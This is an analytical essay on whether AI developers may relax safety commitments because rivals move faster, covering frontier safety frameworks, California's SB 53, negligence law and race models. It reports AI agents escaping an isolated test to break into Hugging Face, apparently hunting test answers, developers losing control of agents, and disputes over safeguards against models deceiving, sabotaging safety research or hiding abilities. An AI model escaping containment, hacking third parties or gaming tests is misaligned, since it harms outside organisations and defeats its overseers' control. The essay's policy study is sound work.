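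The pause followed a breach of another company's systems by a different OpenAI model, so the framework was not the only source of pressure on OpenAI. Still, a leading developer held back work while competing with other developers. The Free Press Journal also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, which could change or remove the competitor clause.

### A softer condition at Google DeepMind, and moving baselines elsewhere

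Google DeepMind took a position in 2025 that resembles Anthropic's later one. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended certain mitigations for the whole industry, saying they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not say what evidence it would need to invoke this competitor trigger, or promise to announce a decision not to adopt the mitigations. Its chief executive has since suggested, as Anthropic's has, that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

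Meta and Microsoft considered competitors' models earlier, when assessing whether their own models had reached a risk threshold. Meta's 2025 framework based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already enabled the same outcome, Meta could argue that its own model had not reached the threshold. Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft considered what a model added to currently available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download.

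Neither of these tests needs a clause about relaxing safeguards, because a rival's release can prevent the duty from arising. Outsiders would also find this harder to notice, since OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a safeguard, but a company with a moving baseline can just report that its model is below the threshold. Fixing the baseline to a year, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some weapons, avoids the problem with few drawbacks.

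### Separate documents for the law

SB 53 holds a large developer to the framework it publishes, so the developer has a reason to be careful about which document that is. Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI now keeps a separate compliance document too.

Laws define catastrophic risk in different ways, so keeping a separate compliance framework spares a company from rewriting its own policy whenever a legislature changes a definition. But it also lets the company make its more ambitious promises in a document that no regulator can enforce. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework as a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models. His criticism appears in a list reproduced by the blogger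 thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

To find out whether California would enforce a competitor trigger, readers need to look for one in the compliance document rather than in Appendix A.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

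Each company agreed to four layers of control, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. It must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess it. An independent committee of the board must receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

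None of the four layers depends on what rivals do. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and that they would implement the controls whether or not a law required it. Anthropic instead treats risk as something no company can control alone.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the accord sets no level of safety. It requires companies to find and fix problems, but it sets no deadline and does not define which risks are too high to accept. A company could have all four layers in place, learn from its auditor that its weights were poorly protected, and release its next model while it worked on the problem. It is much easier for a company to promise checks unconditionally than to make an unconditional promise that might require it to stop. The accord does show that competition does not prevent companies from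 promising outside audits, which several frameworks had left conditional or vague.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Criticism of version 3.0 was mostly about the pause. PC Gamer described Anthropic as abandoning its core commitment, and Calvin's list includes the loss of "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company had chosen flexibility over binding itself in advance.

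Anthropic's fuller explanation has three parts. The first is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act.

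The second part is political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models became this capable, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third is that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

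Only the argument about falling behind supports making safeguards depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Ambiguous tests are a reason to decide in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt, and an impossible safeguard is a reason to allow more time.

The timing also supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for automating research, set at the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, just as this obligation was about to apply, version 3.0 dropped it and replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic was not hiding the issue, since it had by then voluntarily published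 a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive as they studied it. They see three courses Anthropic could have taken. It could have kept its promise to pause and actually paused, which Anthropic believed meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the third, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

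That defence is persuasive about honesty but less so about the old promise. The exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the commitment to pause was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them. The company gained trust from a promise that was weaker than it looked. A drafter can prevent this by putting an exception beside the duty it qualifies.

Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more regardless of what its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation. Their March 2026 objection that Anthropic assesses its own work is now somewhat weaker, because under version 3.2 the Long-Term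 Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

Calvin later criticized not only the policy but also Anthropic's large purchases of computing power, its spending on automated research and its comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by citing, among other things, Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters on biological questions, its delay of an earlier model called Mythos, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. thezvi, often a critic of the company, accepts that these choices came at substantial cost. They are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but they don't show what it would do if safety meant giving up the lead.

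Amodei's writing suggests that losing the lead would matter less than the policy implies. In his November 2026 essay he now wants the industry to slow down, but he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. In a footnote, however, he rejects the common assumption that only the leading company can pull others towards safer practice, and writes that a company in second place can still do so, though less powerfully. If that is right, a careful developer that stops for a few months loses only some of its influence, and Anthropic's argument is a better case for limiting how long the developer must wait than for having no duty to wait.

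## May a developer lawfully postpone a safety duty because a competitor moved faster?

A developer usually may not postpone a safety duty because a competitor moved faster. A regulator or court may give more time to a company that lacks the technique or staff for a safeguard, but it gives little weight to a rival having omitted it. The main exception is a law that enforces whatever a developer has promised, because the developer may have promised to act only if its rivals do.

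Suppose developer A may not release a new model until it has a monitor that detects users who are turning the model into a hacking tool. Rival B releases a similar model without a monitor. A now wants to release its model immediately and add the monitor in six months.

### One release under six wordings

No court has decided A's case under an AI law, so even the firmest answers in the table are based on law about factories, mills and power stations.

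| Wording | May A release now? | Does lost market share count as a cost? | Who must prove what | How sure, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute duty | No | No | The regulator proves that the monitor was missing | Very sure; decided cases |
| "Reasonably practicable" | Probably not | Perhaps, but only sales that A loses for good | A proves that the cost of waiting is grossly disproportionate to the risk | Fairly sure; decided cases on the test, analogy on market share |
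| "Feasible" | No, once the standard applies | Not for A alone, though a regulator may consider harm to the whole industry | The regulator proves that the industry can comply | Sure for one company, less so for an industry; decided cases |
| "State of the art" | No, if a working monitor exists | No | A documents its choice, and the regulator proves a breach | Fairly sure; the wording and an analogy from nuclear law |
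| "Progressively, within available resources" | Only if A lacks the means to finish sooner | Only as a loss of money | A proves that it put safety first | Moderately sure; analogy from the duties of states |
| Publish-and-comply law | It depends on A's own framework | Yes, if the framework allows it | The state proves that A broke its framework | Sure that an unamended promise binds A, unsure about the rest; no decided case |

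If a duty is absolute, the burden of complying with it is no excuse. In *John Summers & Sons v Frost* (1955), the House of Lords held that an employer had to fence a grinding wheel securely, even though doing so would have made the wheel unusable. A is in a better position than that employer, because A's model will still work in six months.

Whether waiting is "reasonably practicable" depends on how its cost compares with its benefit. Suppose A expects £600 million of profit over the six months. If it waits, it will receive £400 million of that later and permanently lose £200 million to B. Under HSE's method for deferred production, A could count only the interest on the £400 million, about £10 million at 5% a year, so waiting costs at most £210 million. Suppose a release without the monitor carries a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does £10 billion of harm, and the monitor would eliminate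 that risk. Waiting then prevents £100 million of expected harm. The cost is 2.1 times the benefit, far below the factor of 10 that HSE used in its chemical plant example, so A must wait.

B's release could also reduce the risk that A's release adds, because attackers could use B's model instead. If A's release added only a tenth as much risk, the benefit of waiting would fall to £10 million, the ratio would rise to 21, and A would have an arguable defence. This would help A's case much more than losing customers to B does. But A would have to prove the smaller figure by estimating how criminals choose between two new products. A judge might also be reluctant to accept this defence because B could make the same argument about A's model.

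Under the American "feasible" test, the reason for the six months matters. If A's engineers cannot finish sooner, A resembles the employers who could get a temporary extension because they lacked specialist staff or equipment. If A could finish now but would lose sales, its hardship is only economic, which Congress excluded as a ground for extensions. In that case, A may also be the kind of laggard that Judge McGowan was willing to see go out of business.

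B's carelessness cannot lower a "state of the art" standard, which follows the best work in a field, not the average. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished this standard from "generally recognised rules of technology" in 1978, in a case about the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. A law that refers to generally recognised rules lets a company wait until most practitioners accept a safeguard. A "state of the art" law can require the most advanced safeguards before they are generally accepted. A has a better argument if nobody has yet made such a monitor work, but B's release is irrelevant to that argument.

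Progressive wording looks the most promising for A, because such a clause requires a plan with a date, and A's date is six months away. But the UN committee would ask whether A had used all its available resources, and A has just paid to train a frontier model. A would also struggle to explain why it could afford to launch the product but not to finish the monitor. Its position improves if it lacks engineers and could not hire them in time at any salary.

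### Waiting until the rules bind everyone

A developer might accept that it owes the safeguard and still argue that the state should enforce the duty against its competitor first. Two American sellers of car parts made a similar argument in *Moog Industries v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958). The commission had ordered them to stop illegal price discrimination, and they wanted the orders postponed until it had issued similar orders against their competitors. The Supreme Court left that choice to the commission and held that courts should overturn it only if the commission has clearly abused its discretion.

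This is probably the closest decided case to A's. A regulator may consider competition when it decides whom to pursue and when, but a company has no right to wait for its rivals. The commission was enforcing a law against unfair pricing, not a safety duty, so the analogy is imperfect. That difference should weaken A's position, because the delay would put strangers at risk. Judge Leventhal likewise refused to exempt a single manufacturer in the car emissions case.

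If competitor B breaches the duty, developer A's one useful option is to report it. If B is in another country and outside the law's jurisdiction, A can ask the legislature or the regulator for a later date for everyone, but A must still comply with the duty until that request is granted.

### When the framework permits the delay

California's SB 53 gives A more freedom to postpone the duty, because it requires a large developer to follow a framework it writes itself. Suppose A commits in its framework to adding the monitor "before release, unless a competitor has released a comparable model without one". B's release satisfies that exception, so A can launch without the monitor and still comply with its framework, and so apparently with the law.

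California could reply that the statute requires a developer to describe how it applies safeguards and then to implement its framework, and that if the developer can drop its safeguards whenever a rival is careless, there is nothing to implement. This argument has some force against a very wide exception, but the law's history counts against it. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written shortly before the bill became law, reported that legislators had just removed outside audits, and that a provision making developers liable for catastrophic harm had already been dropped. A judge would have difficulty finding a minimum level of safety in the bill after these cuts.

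The outcome would then depend on the exact wording of the exception. For example, a developer whose legal framework contained OpenAI's competitor clause would break its own rules if it acted on a rumour or lowered a safeguard without announcing it. A vaguer clause would be harder to violate.

A framework can also contain such weak commitments that a developer needs no exception to them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against such gaps, so a developer might describe the document more favorably. If Gallagher is right, a developer with such a framework could postpone the monitor without giving a reason.

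If A did promise the monitor unconditionally, it can still amend the framework, and "a competitor released first" would be a lawful justification, since SB 53 does not limit the reasons for amending. A would need to make the change before the launch. If it launched before amending, it would breach the version then in force, and a later amendment should not cure the breach.

Under the ban on misleading statements, A cannot claim that the monitor is running when it is not, or that the model's catastrophic risk is low without a reasonable basis for believing so. The ban might also apply if A amends its framework quietly. Suppose A drops its promise just before the launch but leaves the old framework on its website for most of the 30 days that SB 53 allows for publishing a change. If A tells customers during that time that it follows its published framework, they will believe that the monitor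 is in place. The state would have a good case that the statement is materially misleading, and A would have trouble defending it as reasonable.

None of this helps if A is candid, because a developer that publishes its competitor exception, announces its use and accurately describes the missing monitor has misled nobody. The ban requires a developer to disclose the delay, which may drive away customers or staff, but does not require it to wait.

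### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also avoid keeping a promise by reading it narrowly. The first public dispute of this kind under SB 53 began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes the release as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, which cover expert puzzles, real flaws in web applications and complete attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but could not rule it out, and was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

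The disagreement was over which safeguards were required. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires protections to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. These protections guard against a model acting against its developer's wishes, and are separate from the safeguards that stop criminals from misusing it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

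OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the protections were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in OpenAI's tests, and the company's internal safety advisers agreed. OpenAI had included this clarification in the safety report it published with the model.

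Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

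OpenAI's reading is possible, but it handles similar uncertainties inconsistently. The company could not rule out that the model had dangerous hacking abilities, so it assumed the model had them. It also concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests, but it assumed the model lacked that ability. If a safety duty applies only when a model has both abilities, a developer can release the model on time by assuming that the second is absent.

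OpenAI complied if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, but if it changed the meaning, it was an amendment that OpenAI had to publish and justify. Whether a passage in a safety report would meet that requirement is untested. The statute's good-faith exception would not settle the matter, because it covers only statements.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling has followed, so the dispute sets no precedent, and little deters a developer from trying a similar interpretation.

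OpenAI did not need to use its competitor clause or cite competition as its reason, and it did neither, although Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding tools. Other companies have also interpreted their frameworks generously. According to Gallagher, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the rule did not cover models built for coding. Google had promised new evaluations for any update that materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on one benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the model that Google said it was built on. Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, then said in response to a follow-up question that it had done additional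 safety evaluations.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described the incentive behind such readings. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. Still, a regulator that looks only for clauses about competitors will miss much of how competition affects a framework.

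### Can a whole industry be negligent?

Even if A complied with SB 53, a hospital could sue it for negligence if someone used A's unmonitored model to attack the hospital. An American court would normally treat A's compliance with the statute as evidence of care but not as a complete defense. A would then probably argue that it had done what the rest of the industry did.

Judge Learned Hand considered that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs on the same route had picked up the weather forecast and taken shelter. Suitable sets were cheap and reasonably reliable, but only one towing company supplied them to its tugs, and the rest left crews to provide their own.

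Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs' owner liable. He accepted that what companies usually do is often a good guide to what is reasonable, but said that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and that some precautions are so important that nobody is excused for omitting them, even if everyone else omits them too.

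This principle is broader than the facts of the case, because the industry had no settled practice of sailing without radios. Some tugs carried them and some did not, and Hand said that the companies which thought them necessary were right. The case is therefore most useful against A if another developer already runs a similar monitor. A's plan to install the monitor in six months would also hurt it, because A could hardly maintain that nobody thinks the monitor necessary. A's best answer is that a radio set cost very little, while the monitor would cost A six months of sales.

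The strongest argument for following custom is that an industry's practice reflects information a judge lacks. Hundreds of companies may have tried a precaution and dropped it because it failed or made something else worse, while the judge sees, in hindsight, only the one accident it might have prevented. American courts have traditionally accepted a version of this argument for doctors, judging them by the customary practice of their profession. Richard Epstein's *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992) defends custom on similar grounds. It argues that custom should normally settle what care is due between parties who have a contract, because customers and suppliers who deal with each other regularly have good reasons to agree on precautions that are worth their cost.

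That defence partly applies to AI. Developers understand their monitors better than judges do, and a court could require one that hackers easily evade. But the defence is weakest for the people A is most likely to endanger. The barges' owners could have asked for a tug with a radio, whereas a hospital that has never bought anything from A cannot negotiate over A's monitor. Custom in the AI industry is also only a few years old, and companies have formed it while racing one another. If developers omit a safeguard because they fear losing customers, their shared omission is evidence of competition, not of a considered judgement that the safeguard is useless.

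Transformer pointed out that published frameworks create a public record that could help judges and juries decide what counts as "industry standard" or "reasonable care". A strict framework could therefore raise the standard for developers that never promised the same. If the frameworks all contained competitor triggers, they might lower it, although under *The T.J. Hooper* industry practice does not by itself determine what care is reasonable.

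A negligence claim normally comes after the harm, however, so the threat of one gives developer A a reason to wait but does not stop the release.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that in July about 700 agents escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. They reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face thinks they were looking for the answers to the test.

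The state makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

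Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 could in principle support the first claim, but press accounts of the complaint describe no such allegation. The older laws may fit better. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm. Under a general law against deception, the state also doesn't have to prove what OpenAI's framework required.

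Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but the order and the loss of profits are a larger threat to OpenAI than these penalties. OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it could also count each misleading statement.

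California's complaint against OpenAI treats competitive haste as a fault. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court accepts this account, OpenAI's haste will weaken its position. Haste could help OpenAI only against the nuisance claim, where California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could answer that fast testing has a high social value, perhaps because defenders need capable models before attackers get them.

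OpenAI's public reply so far is different. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson complained that the state was singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, and said OpenAI took the problem seriously and wanted to advance safety standards "for the entire industry". The company also denies obstructing the investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

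The first part of that reply has some truth to it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own systems broke into places they should not have. Johnson notes that METR, a non-profit evaluator, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But the authorities are examining other developers too. Myrow reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, and Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta said in September his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

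The reply is a weak legal defence. *Moog* lets the government proceed against one company first, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a failing is not excused merely because it is common. OpenAI may also have known more than its rivals. NPR reports that, after the attack, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. In the British noise cases, a company with better knowledge had to act sooner than others. OpenAI has since built more isolated test environments and added monitoring, though a California court generally cannot treat later improvements as proof of fault.

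The reply works better as an argument for new legislation. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. A stricter statute would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

No court has ruled on either claim yet. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the parties settle first, there may be neither, and California's courts will not have decided how much an industry-wide problem excuses one company.

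## Would allowing postponement make the race more or less dangerous?

Existing law gives developers little room to postpone a safeguard because of a competitor, but a legislature could give them more. Allowing postponement would probably make the race more dangerous if each developer decided for itself when a rival had been careless. A rule that ties postponement to competitors' conduct can also support caution, but only if developers would rather all wait than all race, and can see quickly and accurately what the others are doing.

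### The two arguments

Supporters of postponement share Anthropic's fear that if only careful developers stop, the least careful one will set the pace. They can add that the public learns little from a rule that everyone expects developers to break. If a law forbids releasing a model without a certain monitor, and each developer believes that obeying alone would ruin its business, developers will argue that their models fall outside the definition, much as OpenAI and its critics argued over GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer that may lawfully announce "we dropped this safeguard because B has none" at least leaves a record that a regulator can check.

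Opponents reply that developers can cite one another, so one developer's missing monitor could soon become an excuse for the whole industry. Claims about rivals are also hard to check. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A developer in that position may sincerely but wrongly believe that a rival is careless.

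A developer that expects to be allowed to postpone also has less reason to pay for the monitor early, so it is more likely to be unprepared when a rival launches. The car emissions case is consistent with this concern but doesn't prove it. Chrysler prepared far less than Ford and General Motors, although the same escape clause applied to all three.

### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to wait for a safeguard or rush out a model without it. The market is worth 100. They share it equally if they make the same choice, but a developer that rushes alone takes 80 and leaves the other 20. Each rushed release carries a separate chance of a disaster that wipes out both developers' profits. The table gives their expected profits for three invented levels of that chance.

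| What they do | 10% risk per rushed release | 50% risk | 70% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only A rushes | A 72, B 18 | A 40, B 10 | A 24, B 6 |
| Both rush | 40.5 each | 12.5 each | 4.5 each |

At 10%, A does better by rushing whatever B does. It gets 72 instead of 50 if B waits, and 40.5 instead of 18 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 40.5 each, less than the 50 each would get if both waited. Rushing remains the better choice for each up to 37.5%. Between 37.5% and 60%, each does best by copying the other, so they could settle on either waiting or rushing. Above 60%, waiting is better whatever the other does.

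These thresholds are high because the developers consider only their own profits, not the harm to everyone else. They also depend on the payoff for rushing alone. If that payoff were 55 instead of 80, a developer whose rival waited would also wait once the risk passed about 9%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game with the same pattern. Two developers that are always safe earn 59 each. A developer that is always unsafe earns 121.6 against a safe rival, but keeps it only if it avoids a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below about 51%, the only stable outcome is for both developers to be unsafe. If it is above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those levels, both outcomes are stable.

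It is hard to tell which column describes the real industry. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), someone at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But developers would give the same answer at 10% as at 50%, because in both columns they prefer waiting together to rushing together. The columns differ in whether developers would keep waiting once their rivals had stopped.

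### When a trigger sustains caution

Suppose that both developers promise to wait unless the other rushes, and that each can see immediately what the other does. At 10% risk, A can no longer get 72 by rushing, because B would rush too. A gets 50 if it waits and 40.5 if it rushes, so it waits. The best theoretical argument for a competitor trigger is therefore that it deters the rival from rushing, in which case neither developer invokes it.

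The deterrent depends on how quickly B reacts. If A can collect more than about 30% of a lone rusher's extra profit before B reacts, rushing pays again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a fuller version in which two companies continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Let *a* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Both companies can keep to the pace of safety research if the hazard of racing is at least

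(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*),

but all-out racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by slowing down alone, until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*a*. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *g* is one half, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard, faster safety research (*g* = 0.75) would halve both limits and make caution easier to sustain.

Between the limits, both companies will stay cautious if each threatens to race forever once the other stops being cautious. Below the lower limit, this threat cannot keep them cautious, because progress makes both companies richer and they prefer to race. The public might still prefer caution, since the companies' profits don't account for the public's losses. A voluntary trigger therefore fails when developers tolerate a risk that everyone else finds unacceptable.

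Secrecy weakens the threat, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in the middle range of risk, caution lasts only if this lag is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on unreleased models.

### When mistaken beliefs undo it

A trigger can also be set off by mistake. Suppose two cautious developers each have a 2% chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other has rushed, and that whichever one does so then rushes permanently. The other sees a real rush and rushes too. The chance that both stay cautious for a year is 0.98^24, or about 62%. In the other 38% of cases, they end up racing although neither intended to start.

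Doubt about whether a rival would ever stop does similar damage. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot restart, and its rival may be one that never stops. If the companies trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, they might both stop at once or both race for ever.

Better monitoring can make the race more dangerous before it makes it safer. If news of a stop travels quickly, each company is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. In one illustration, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. They race when the average delay in detecting a stop is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units of time. With longer delays, stopping together works, and with shorter ones, one company can profitably stop first.

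Anthropic has promised to match its competitors' caution once it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If every developer adopted the same term and had no other reason to be careful, they would all wait for evidence that none of them was producing, so such a clause needs at least one developer willing to be careful first.

### More racers and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team makes a single choice. Each of *n* teams draws a capability at random between 0 and *μ*, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, so choosing a lower safety level helps a team win. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins,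 to 1, where it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows even its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. The table uses this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, with *μ* = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
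| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about capabilities. Extra teams can reduce the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until no team gains by trimming further. A series of competitor clauses could work the same way.

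The finding about information can be reconciled with the case for transparency because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In the 2013 model, teams learn how close the race is but cannot respond to one another's safety choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they can see a rival speed up and retaliate. A rule that made developers publish their test scores but not their safeguards could therefore give them only the more dangerous kind of knowledge.

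In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. If the market is large enough, they race even though the expected value of success is negative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries in which the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, second place is almost as good as first, and self-interest can favour a moratorium.

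*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: impatience, the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for position. A competitor trigger mainly addresses the contest. A developer certain that its rivals would wait might still hurry for the other two reasons.

None of this theory properly tests Anthropic's claim that a careful developer should stay in front so that it can do safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety improves at a fixed speed no matter who leads, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two identical rivals. If leading makes everyone's AI safer, these models leave out the main benefit of keeping up.

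### Five small additions

Developers can each pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk keeps growing. If five developers each carry an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. Without the fifth developer it would be about 7.8%, so the fifth adds about 1.8 percentage points. If a regulator allowed any developer to add up to 2 points, all five would pass, and so would a sixth and a seventh.

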